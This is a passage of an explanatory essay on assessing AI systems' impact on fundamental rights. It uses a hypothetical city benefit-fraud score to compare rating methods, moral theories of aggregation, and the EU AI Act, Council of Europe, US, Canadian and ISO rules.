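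The assessor combines the four elements into one rating by looking up each pair in a table instead of calculating. Whoever writes the table must therefore decide each case openly. They might rate a very severe but unlikely harm as a high risk, for example, and anyone can read that entry and disagree with it. Mantelero wants the criteria behind the table to be transparent and thinks that no single table suits every use of AI. That makes sense, since hospitals and music apps require caution for different reasons, but allowing different tables also lets an organisation design one that suits its own product.

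The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has put the approach into practice. Mantelero led the working group for its model, which the authority tried on four real cases before presenting it to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. In APDCAT's interview *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*, he says the model has four levels because too many assessors would choose the middle one if there were three or five. He describes the scale as symmetric, with the levels spread evenly. If a table also treats likelihood and severity alike, it will give a very severe but unlikely harm the same rating as a slight but very likely one, which conflicts with the UN guide.

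On 7 October 2026 the authority released free software based on the model. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), users describe their system, select the rights it affects and enter four risk ratings for each. They then add protective measures, and the program recalculates the remaining risk. It runs on the user's computer without a remote connection, so an organisation can describe its weaknesses frankly without sending them to anyone. The authority says the results depend on what the organisation enters.

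Separate ratings help city officials decide what to fix. If the risk to equal treatment is rated "very high" and the risk to data protection "low", they know that they need to reduce the errors affecting the minority, and that better encryption will not help. They can also see whether a measure has worked for the right it was meant to protect. With only a total score, they might spend their money on whatever lowered the total most cheaply.

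The ratings still depend heavily on the assessor. To rate exposure, for example, the assessor must choose which group to measure against. The city wrongly suspends 4% of all claimants, 20% of minority claimants and, if it has a million residents, 0.4% of residents. An official who wanted a low rating would use the last figure. Mantelero rules that out because the comparison should include only people whom the system could affect, but choosing between 4% and 20% takes an understanding of discrimination that a form cannot supply. He told APDCAT that the result will always depend on the expert's skill and judgement, and that very few people have the right experience so far. He also said that the four cases showed the model worked well, but he designed it and is not a neutral judge. A successful trial by the people who built a method also does not show whether two independent teams would give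 the same ratings.

A four-level scale is also coarse. If the city halves its wrongful suspensions, 2,000 fewer people lose their income, but the rating may stay at "very high". An official who is judged by the rating then has little reason to improve the system. The city should therefore record the underlying figures beside each rating, including how many people lost payments, for how long, and how many of them lost their homes.

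## Whether benefits can offset harm to rights

Ratings for severity and likelihood tell the city how bad its wrongful suspensions are. They don't tell it whether the money it recovers from fraudsters could justify them. Some critics think that a framework which compares the two has already stopped protecting rights. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk management accepts some remaining risk.
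2. It often decides how much risk to accept by comparing harms with benefits.
3. Rights exist to stop a society from sacrificing individuals for a greater total benefit.
4. A framework that lets benefits offset interferences therefore fails to protect rights.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Risk management does accept some remaining risk. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until they can judge what is left to be acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, contrasts it with the GDPR, which he reads as keeping data processing off the market if it still poses a high risk to people's rights. (Strictly, the GDPR makes the organisation consult the data protection authority, which can then forbid the processing.)

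But a government can accept some risk of mistakes and still respect people's rights. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and a country that refused to accept any such risk could not hold trials. A country owes defendants a procedure that makes mistakes rare and corrects them. By that standard, the city may run a benefits office that occasionally suspends the wrong person, but not one that gets four out of five suspensions wrong and continues anyway.

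Comparing harms with benefits is also common, even where the rules don't allow it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, examined a draft of the Act that required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", whatever the cost. The European Commission had already insisted on this for medical devices, and some consultants responded by advising manufacturers to put their economic reasoning in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would prefer the comparison to be made openly. They point out that nobody wants a speed limit of five kilometres per hour, although it would save lives. For AI, they suggest a rule from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an organisation skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

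Under NIST's framework, developers should look for ways to increase the benefits of AI as well as reduce its harms. Mantelero's main worry is that this leaves companies to decide for themselves which benefits to society justify restricting other people's rights, because human rights law lists harms to avoid but there is no such list of benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept much of this, and want regulators and affected groups to have a say in that decision. They cite Google's announcement that, to keep up with a competitor, it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted.

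Mantelero thinks public bodies may be more justified in weighing interests, because the law gives them a mandate and they answer to the public. This argument gives the city only limited support. If the city has a million residents, claimants make up a tenth of them and minority claimants a hundredth, so a council could treat both groups badly and still win the next election.

### Limits that the law allows

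Rights are meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed for others' benefit, but only a few, such as freedom from torture, are so absolute that no benefit can justify limiting them. Most others can be limited if the limit passes the test in Article 52(1) of the EU Charter. The limit must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, be proportionate and respect the essence of the right, the core without which it would be empty. For example, a one-month deadline for appealing a city's decision limits claimants' right to a remedy but leaves its essence intact, which a ban on all appeals would not.

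A cost-benefit sum instead subtracts the value of the harm from the savings. Suppose the 1,000 fraudsters would each have collected €800 a month for another year, so stopping them saves €9.6 million. Suppose also that an economist values the hardship from each wrongful suspension, after repayment, at €2,000, or €8 million for all 4,000 people. The savings exceed the hardship by €1.6 million, and on that figure alone the city should keep the score.

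Under Article 52(1), the €1.6 million would be irrelevant if no law allowed the scoring or if claimants had no way to appeal. The city would also have to show that no milder measure would work. Caseworkers could catch the same fraud by properly checking all 5,000 files before any payment stopped. The economist would recommend this too, since the checks would cost €500,000, at €100 per file, and prevent most of the €8 million in hardship.

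The methods can lead to different decisions when checks are expensive. At €2,000 per file, the checks would cost €10 million, and under the sum the city would carry on without them. A court could consider the cost, but it would not have to treat a euro saved by the city as equal to a euro's worth of hardship for someone who cannot pay the rent. The engineering rule would also be stricter than the sum. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the harm prevented, the city would have to pay for the checks. Since the checks would cost more than the score recovers, the city would do better to switch the score off.

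A British case shows that a use of AI can be proportionate, meaning its benefits justify its harm to rights, and still be unlawful. *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (Etherton, Sharp and Singh, 2020) was an appeal about a police trial of live facial recognition. According to Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), the police won on proportionality. They lost because their policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, a flaw that catching more suspects could not have offset.

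The last stage of the legal test, which asks whether the burden on people is excessive, does weigh benefits against harm. But a limit on a right reaches this stage only after passing the earlier ones, and the organisation restricting the right has to justify doing so. Mantelero adds that courts weigh interests that legislation and earlier judgments have defined. An official who fills in an impact assessment alone has none of these constraints unless somebody reviews the result.

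Gasiola and colleagues find a similar structure in the AI Act. In their reading, harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, but the purpose is taken into account when the harm does not reach the core. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. The exempted systems interfere with employees as severely as the banned ones, but for a different reason.

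In HUDERIA's triage, a team considers both whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its use is incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To help with the comparison, the Council of Europe provides "zero questions". One is whether existing technologies or processes could solve the problem better, given the risk that AI would add. This resembles the legal test of necessity, and the city would have to consider whether its caseworkers could do better before buying a score. Other zero questions are whether the effects would be equitable across groups, whether the data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to reduce the risks.

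A team should decide whether a system is compatible with human rights before considering its benefits, which may include social benefits beyond the system's main purpose. A team that starts with the benefits may be reluctant to reject a project that already looks worthwhile. HUDERIA's triage instructions, however, list the benefits question first and give no test for incompatibility. The stages of Article 52(1) could provide one.

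The argument against weighing therefore succeeds if "offset" means subtracting benefits from interferences and reporting only the remainder, because a net gain of €1.6 million doesn't show what happened to the 4,000 people. It fails against a framework that records every interference in full before assessing whether the law permits it.

### Jones and the World Cup

The weighing that remains raises the older question of whether many small gains can ever outweigh one person's grave loss. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks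 will continue.

Scanlon thinks Jones should be freed at once, however many people are watching. No viewer could reasonably claim that missing part of a match is worse than what Jones is going through, and a million viewers each have only that same weak complaint. Under pure aggregation, which adds all gains and losses into one total, the answer depends on the size of the audience. If an hour of shocks is 100,000 times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football, Jones has to wait once more than 100,000 people are watching. The philosopher Hart points out that pure aggregation has such consequences even if the small losses are only fleeting itches.

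Most people who benefit from fast roads also run the risk, and each could reasonably accept a tiny chance of dying in exchange for a lifetime of convenient travel. Most people's acceptance of some deaths in return for faster journeys therefore supports pure aggregation less than it seems to. In the city, different people get the benefit and the risk. Spread over a million residents, €9.6 million is €9.60 each. Someone who never claims a benefit gets this without running any risk, while an average minority claimant runs a 20% risk of wrongly losing her income.

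### Limited aggregation

Never adding up losses would also be a mistake, since a rescuer would then have to save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a middle position called limited aggregation. On this view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of claims that count.

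In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve looks for the cut-off between harms that can add up to outweigh a death and harms that cannot. He imagines one person weighing a harm to herself against a stranger's life. She may save her own arm rather than the stranger, so enough lost arms can outweigh a death. No number of sore throats can, because she may not let the stranger die to avoid one. If each person with a minor complaint would have to give way to the stranger alone, they cannot override his claim together.

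By this test, each resident's €9.60 doesn't count against the mother's five months without her payment, because no resident could decently keep the money knowing she went without hers as a result. The answer may change if the city would spend the savings on something serious. At €9,600 a year per person, €9.6 million would pay for home care for 1,000 disabled residents, and someone about to lose her carer has a claim comparable to the mother's. But officials can attach a good cause to almost any saving. If the city could raise the same money by charging every resident €9.60, the alternative to the suspensions is a small tax, not the loss of anyone's care.

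The city also faces a stricter standard than a rescuer, because it inflicts the loss itself. Tomlin (2017) notes in *On Limited Aggregation* that even someone who would cure enough headaches rather than save a life can consistently deny that it is permissible to kill someone to cure those headaches. Limited aggregation therefore shows which benefits are too small to count, but not that larger ones justify a wrongful suspension.

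Tomlin's main objection to the view is that it fails when a group contains people with claims of different strength. He supposes that mild impairments count against severe ones, and severe ones against death, but mild ones do not count against death. A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, and should save the 100 because there are so many more of them. Then the crew learns that one of the 100 is dying. If every claim has to be comparable to the strongest one in the whole situation, the mild claims no longer count. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew should now save the ten, and the dying person's presence has made his own group less worth saving.

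The obvious repair, comparing each claim only with those on the other side, has faults of its own. Suppose the crew is narrowly right to save ten people from severe impairment rather than one man from death. Then one person facing a mild impairment joins the dying man, and a billion people facing mild impairments join the ten. The one person's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion claims don't count because they are compared with a death. Under this rule, that single extra claim could make it right to save the dying man's group instead. Tomlin tries two more elaborate versions, finds similar faults in both and fears that no version can avoid them all.

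Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, answers a related objection by the philosopher Joe Horton. Hart agrees that a result like the one with the billion people would be devastating, but argues that limited aggregation can avoid it. Limited aggregation cannot avoid the result that two groups which each lose separately may win when combined, but Hart does not think this is devastating. It is still a practical problem for officials. If the city assessed fraud scores for housing benefit and child benefit separately, it might have to reject both, but it might be able to approve them together. Assessors should therefore test whether the answer changes when they split a project up or bundle it with another.

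These objections are serious problems for a complete theory of whom to help. They do less to weaken the judgement about Jones, or the judgement that €9.60 is no reason to leave an innocent person without an income. Every alternative also has awkward results, and pure aggregation implies that Jones should be left in the transmitter room.

### Small losses to everyone

Limited aggregation seems to be a problem for anyone concerned about societal harm, where each person's loss is often small. If trivial losses never count against grave ones, the privacy of half a million people scanned by a camera cannot outweigh the rescue of one kidnapped child. The judges in *Bridges* reasoned similarly about privacy. In a passage that Deka Chambers quote, they said that a slight impact does not become weightier just because it also affects other people: "It is not a question of simple multiplication."

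But a small loss can be disregarded only when something much graver competes with it. Suppose a shopping centre scans the same half a million faces to choose which adverts to display. The gain to each shopper is as small as the loss of privacy, so all the losses count and their number matters. Many disputes about societal harm similarly weigh small losses to many people against convenience or revenue.

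Small losses can also add up to a large one for the same person. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability of harm may be low for a single interaction but high over a year. One scan is trivial and might pass if judged alone, but a city that scans every street every day, each time for a good reason, puts its residents under permanent surveillance. Horton argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results in series of decisions like this. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu, 2021) defends limited aggregation by rejecting the principles about choices over time that Horton relies on. Whoever is right, the city should assess a year of scanning as one decision, because that is what its residents will experience.

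Some societal harm consists of large losses to particular people rather than small losses to many. If a secretly biased chatbot changes the result of an election, the average voter may lose little, but the new government may abolish a benefit that some people need to live on. Those people's claims are as strong as Jones's, but an assessor who divides the harm by the number of voters will overlook them.

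### Three decision rules

A framework can turn these ideas into a prohibition, a threshold or a balancing test.

| Rule | What the city asks | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Is this a use that no benefit can justify? | Officials cannot argue their way round it | It blocks useful cases unless lawmakers add exceptions |
| Threshold | Does the harm stay below a fixed limit? | Larger savings do not move the limit | It ignores avoidable harm below the limit |
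| Balancing | Do the benefits justify the harm that remains? | It can take all the facts into account | It favours whoever chooses and values the benefits |

The AI Act contains a short list of prohibitions. Such rules suit uses that violate the core of a right, where case-by-case decisions would let powerful organisations argue for exceptions. But they are also rigid. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that sorting systems by their intended use can settle the balance in advance and make the rules too strict or too lenient as circumstances change.

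The same paper proposes a balancing test in which a system may be suitable despite its risk if the benefits "significantly outweigh" the detriments, and unsuitable if the reverse is true. Close cases meet neither condition. The test doesn't require the benefits to go to the people at risk, so it could approve the city's score because of its €9.6 million in savings.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals with the most capable models, treats risks above its thresholds as absolute, meaning that no benefit could excuse a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. A threshold for the city might be one wrongful suspension per 1,000 claimants, or 100 people. The present score's error rate is forty times that limit. But even 100 mistakes could all fall on the minority and affect 1% of its claimants, so the limit has to apply to each group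 as well as to the total. Someone other than the city should set it, because otherwise the city could raise it when the score fails.

The rules work best in sequence, with balancing last. Nobody should weigh the savings until they have established that the use is not prohibited and that its harm is below the threshold. The city's score would fail the threshold test. If the city cut its mistakes to 80, spread evenly across groups, it could ask whether catching fraud justified them. It would still have to prevent any of those mistakes that a caseworker could catch at reasonable cost, and compensate the people it wrongly suspended.

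## What laws and standards for AI uses require

Lawmakers have already made some of these decisions for the city. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI whatever their benefits, imposes detailed duties on a longer list of high-risk uses and leaves most others unregulated. Elsewhere, governments and standards bodies rely mainly on assessments, many of which nobody outside the organisation has to read.

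### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and manipulation that causes significant harm. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and normally only with approval from a court or independent authority.

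The city could be breaking the AI Act's ban on social scoring without knowing it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the ban's full wording. It covers systems that evaluate people over time from their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The city feeds its model claimants' health and housing records, so a claimant could lose her income because of something she told a doctor. A court would have to decide whether those records are closely enough related to benefit fraud. The Act's ban on predicting crimes from profiling alone could also apply if benefit fraud is a crime.

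The AI Act's newest ban concerns child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented. The European Union added it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it has applied since 2 December. A provider may not sell an app designed to undress people in photographs. It also may not offer a general system without reasonable safeguards if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images, so the ban can apply to a chatbot like Grok. The ban applies to fewer of the people who request the images, because the Act's duties for deployers don't cover personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore doesn't breach the Act, though they may still be committing a crime.

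The next tier is high-risk systems, some of which are parts of products such as lifts and medical devices, where a failure could injure someone. Annex III lists the rest, which are used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. It includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so the city's score is high-risk if it isn't banned. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds almost no duties for minimal-risk software such as spam filters.

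The Commission can add uses to Annex III, within the areas it already covers, if they are at least as risky as those on the list. Its criteria include how intense the harm is, how many people it could affect, whether one group would suffer disproportionately and whether people can opt out. It must also consider how easily the outcome can be reversed. An adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so the Commission could not treat wrongful suspensions as easily reversible just because the city repays the money. These criteria bind only the Commission, so a city assessing its own system doesn't have to use them.

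### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
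- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption would probably cover a program that sorts benefit applications by language, but it never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or finances. The city's score does this, so the vendor can't avoid the rules by calling it "preparatory" and pointing out that a caseworker signs each decision.

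The exemption's weakness is that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. A provider must record its reasons before it sells the system, show them to regulators on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the requirement to summarise those reasons in the database, so a group representing claimants will be able to see there that a provider has claimed the exemption, but not why.

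### The provider's duty and the deployer's

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against thresholds set in advance and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

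But the provider is responsible only for risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor of the fraud score can correct training data that over-represent the minority and warn buyers that the score is unreliable for people with irregular incomes. It cannot make the city give its caseworkers more than ninety seconds per file.

The deployer is responsible for risks of that kind. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The requirement does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. A private employer that screens applicants with AI needs no FRIA, although hiring is on the high-risk list. Under Article 26, the employer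 must still tell applicants that it uses the system, monitor how the system works, and appoint competent people to oversee it.

The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it when the facts change. A city that builds its own model must comply with both Article 9 and Article 27. The table shows what a FRIA must contain and what an honest one for the fraud score might include.

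| Required content | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | Caseworkers receive a score and decide whether to suspend a payment |
| How long and how often | Every month, for three years |
| Who is likely to be affected | All claimants, especially the minority and people without savings |
| Specific risks of harm | Wrongful suspension, debt, eviction and unequal treatment |
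| Human oversight | A caseworker checks each file, currently for ninety seconds |
| What happens if the harm occurs | Restore the payment, compensate the claimant and hear appeals quickly |

Article 27 doesn't set a scale for severity or a limit above which the city must abandon the project, and it doesn't oblige the city to consult any claimants. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Both criticisms are fair. A deployer could describe a serious risk accurately, write down a weak response and go ahead.

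The deployer must send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but it doesn't need the regulator's approval. Public bodies must also put a summary of their findings in the EU database, where the public can usually read it, but banks don't have to publish one. Article 27, which requires the FRIA, is not on the Act's general list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend largely on national law.

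The effect of fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) will depend largely on whether regulators read them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) has called for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. Without these, regulators might not read a FRIA until a newspaper or a court asked for it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

EU legislators' main change was to postpone the high-risk rules, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time.

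| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including FRIAs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay's effects will last longer than sixteen months, because the Act treats older systems leniently. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. According to the preamble to the amendments, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A bank could apparently buy an unchanged credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to carry out a FRIA, if the vendor had lawfully sold the first copy by November 2027. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for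 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If the city installs its score before December 2027, claimants could wait almost three more years for the Act's protection. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

Another amendment lets deployers reuse the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR often requires before risky processing. Where that assessment already meets part of Article 27, the deployer may now refer to it or copy the relevant passages into the FRIA, so the city doesn't have to describe the same database twice. However, as Mantelero complains, GDPR assessments tend to neglect rights other than data protection, and a city that copies one may copy its omissions too.

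One change should help officials find discrimination. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the amendments extend this permission to deployers. The city could use it to compare wrongful suspensions between the minority and everyone else, provided it shows that other data would not be enough, restricts access to the sensitive data and deletes them afterwards. But the new article does not require anyone to look for bias, so a city can choose not to use the permission.

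Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, will have to request documents produced under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. If other laws let them ask the city directly, they can still do so. Otherwise, they will depend on how quickly the authority responds.

The European Commission published a draft FRIA template, with an explanatory notice, on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. It has also invited deployers to try the questions on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and will be able to fill it in online. A common form should make assessments easier to compare, although it could also encourage officials to stop thinking once they have filled in every box.

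### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the UK and the US were among the first to sign. The treaty binds only the states and organisations that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

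The convention covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks by other means. The treaty's obligations do not cover national defence or activities to protect national security. Article 16 requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. These measures must take account of how severe and likely the risks are and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights may be affected. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

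HUDERIA is a method for such assessments, but according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, parties to the convention may adopt it, adapt parts of it or develop their own. A country could therefore comply with the convention without asking its cities to rate scale, scope and reversibility.

### American rules and guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides harm into three categories. Harm to people covers individuals, groups and society, and the Australian scheme closely resembles this part. Harm to an organisation includes financial losses and damage to its reputation. Harm to an ecosystem covers interconnected systems such as supply chains and global finance, as well as natural resources and the environment. This last category would include a failure that spread from one bank's trading software to others, which an assessor looking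 only for individual victims might miss.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revised framework could keep its category of societal harm, since the examples it gives are harms to democratic participation and access to education. But assessors would have less reason to look for misinformation, one of the main ways AI could affect an election.

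Federal agencies have binding instructions for their own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget created separate categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. It presumed that AI used to detect fraud in government services was rights-impacting. Agencies using rights-impacting systems had to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination, consult affected communities and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

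A new memorandum replaced these rules in April 2025 and merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate. They had a year to adopt these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in particular cases.

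The change in duties matters more than the change of name. A wrongful loss of benefits is still a significant effect, and the mother in the city's case would still want the human review. But the new memorandum dropped the separate duties on algorithmic discrimination and opting out. An agency could now fix individual mistakes on appeal without investigating why so many of them affected one minority. It might also argue that a score was not a "principal basis" for the decision because it was only one of several factors. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), however the deployer describes the score's role.

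### Canada's assessment and the ISO standard

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The government amended the underlying directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply. The assessment's questionnaire covers effects on the rights, health and economic interests of individuals and communities, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. Its score places the system at one of four levels, from little, easily reversed impact to very high, irreversible impact.

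The level determines what the department must do. From level II up, the department needs a review by outside or independent experts. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Departments also publish their completed assessments, which journalists and claimants can then check.

Safeguards can lower a system's impact score enough that the department may let it decide without a person. For example, a system at 55% of the maximum score belongs to level III, which starts just above 50%, but the 15% deduction for safeguards lowers its score to about 47%, which is level II. Good data security could thus help remove the human decision-maker, although it does nothing to make the decisions more accurate.

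ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives any organisation guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and societies. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, how to record benefits and harms, and when a use is sensitive enough to need closer attention. Each organisation sets its own thresholds and scales, so two firms could follow the standard and reach different conclusions about the same system.

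ISO/IEC 42005 contains only recommendations, so organisations do not have to follow it and cannot fail it. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements, including a process for impact assessment, and auditors can certify organisations against it. Certification is evidence that a company manages AI systematically, but not that a particular fraud score is fair.

### How the instruments compare

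| Instrument | Who counts as harmed | What triggers the duty | How it weighs harms | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | People, through health, safety and fundamental rights | Providing a high-risk system | Reduce risks until the rest is acceptable | Usually the provider first, then regulators | Binding from December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 27 | People and groups likely to be affected | First use by certain deployers | No set method | A regulator receives the results | Binding from December 2027 |
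| Council of Europe convention | People, democracy and the rule of law | Public use of AI; states choose how to cover companies | Severity and probability in context | National oversight bodies | Treaty, binding on its parties once in force |
| NIST framework | People, groups, society, organisations and ecosystems | The organisation's own choice | Probability and size of harm; the organisation sets its tolerance | No required outside check | Voluntary |
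| US federal memorandum | People and organisations whose rights or safety are at stake | A significant decision based mainly on AI | The agency judges impacts and accepts the remaining risk | Reviewers within the agency; the White House receives reports | Binding on federal agencies |
| Canada's assessment | Individuals, communities and ecosystems | A federal department automates a decision | Points, leading to four levels | Expert reviewers from level II; the public can read the results | Binding on federal departments |
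| ISO/IEC 42005 | Individuals, groups and societies | The organisation's own choice | The organisation sets its own scales | No required outside check | Voluntary |

Because the city is in the EU, the only foreign texts it could use are the voluntary ones, and neither North American mandate would bind a city anyway. The AI Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with a definition of risk that refers to society as a whole.

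### Does societal harm count only through individual rights?

Smuha's worry about individual complaints suggests a criticism of these texts too. Their binding duties seem to cover societal harm mostly when someone can restate it as an interference with a person's rights. Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its stated aims include protecting democracy and the rule of law, which the European Commission's summary of the Act lists alongside health, safety and fundamental rights.

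The wording of Article 1 does not give the defenders enough support, because it includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the Charter's fundamental rights. The Charter's preamble mentions democracy and the rule of law as principles, but the Charter gives people particular rights, such as the right to vote in European and local elections or to have a fair trial. An assessor who follows Article 1 will therefore look for a person whose right is at risk.

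The Act's duties are narrower still. Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 27 covers harm to categories of people and groups. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a FRIA is meant to find risks to "the rights of individuals or groups of individuals". The ban on manipulation requires significant harm to a person or a group. A company that changed the result of an election by secretly persuading one voter in 500 could argue that no voter suffered significant harm, since those it persuaded merely chose a different candidate.

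The criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list also treat harms and benefits unequally. They refer to multiple persons and particular groups when the Commission considers how far a harm extends, but to individuals, groups and "society at large" when it considers benefits. The Commission could therefore count the public money saved by a fraud score as a benefit, while no criterion would specifically cover the damage to lawful administration.

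The defenders have better evidence in Annex III, which lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour and systems that help judges apply the law. Lawmakers listed these uses without waiting for a voter or defendant to complain. In a passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the preamble also recognises "societal" harm alongside physical, psychological and economic harm. Courts can use such passages to interpret an unclear article, but not to add a duty to it.

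Even the entry on elections leaves gaps. It depends on what the provider intends, so the owner of a general chatbot could deny that it meant to influence anyone. A political party that openly used a high-risk persuasion system would not normally have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. The provider would have to manage the risks, but the party would not have to assess how its choice of messages and target voters might affect the election.

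Individual rights can also protect shared interests. A claimant's right to an effective remedy gives the city a reason to explain its scores and hear appeals quickly, which also helps residents who never claim benefits. Courts know how to enforce individual rights, whereas an undefined duty to "protect democracy" would be much harder to apply.

The Council of Europe's convention shows that lawmakers can do more without abandoning rights. Article 5 obliges parties to seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence and access to justice, and to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. These duties apply even if nobody has proved a personal loss. But they fall on states, and the EU intends to implement the convention through the AI Act and its other existing laws, so the treaty alone would not add a question to the city's form.

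Under Article 27, the city could complete that form truthfully without recording that its caseworkers have stopped applying the law themselves. The Commission could use its explanatory notice to encourage deployers to include such effects, for example in the part on human oversight. Legislators would have to amend the article to require a separate assessment of harm to public institutions.

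## Societal and catastrophic risks of general-purpose AI

The vendor of the city's fraud score might build it on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, and vendors in fifty other cities might use the same model. If the model treats clumsy spelling in a claimant's letter as a sign of dishonesty, all of those scores will penalise people who write in a second language. Each city could complete its assessment without learning that the fault came from the model or that other cities shared it. The AI Act therefore gives the developers of the most capable models separate duties, based on the concept of systemic risk.

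### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

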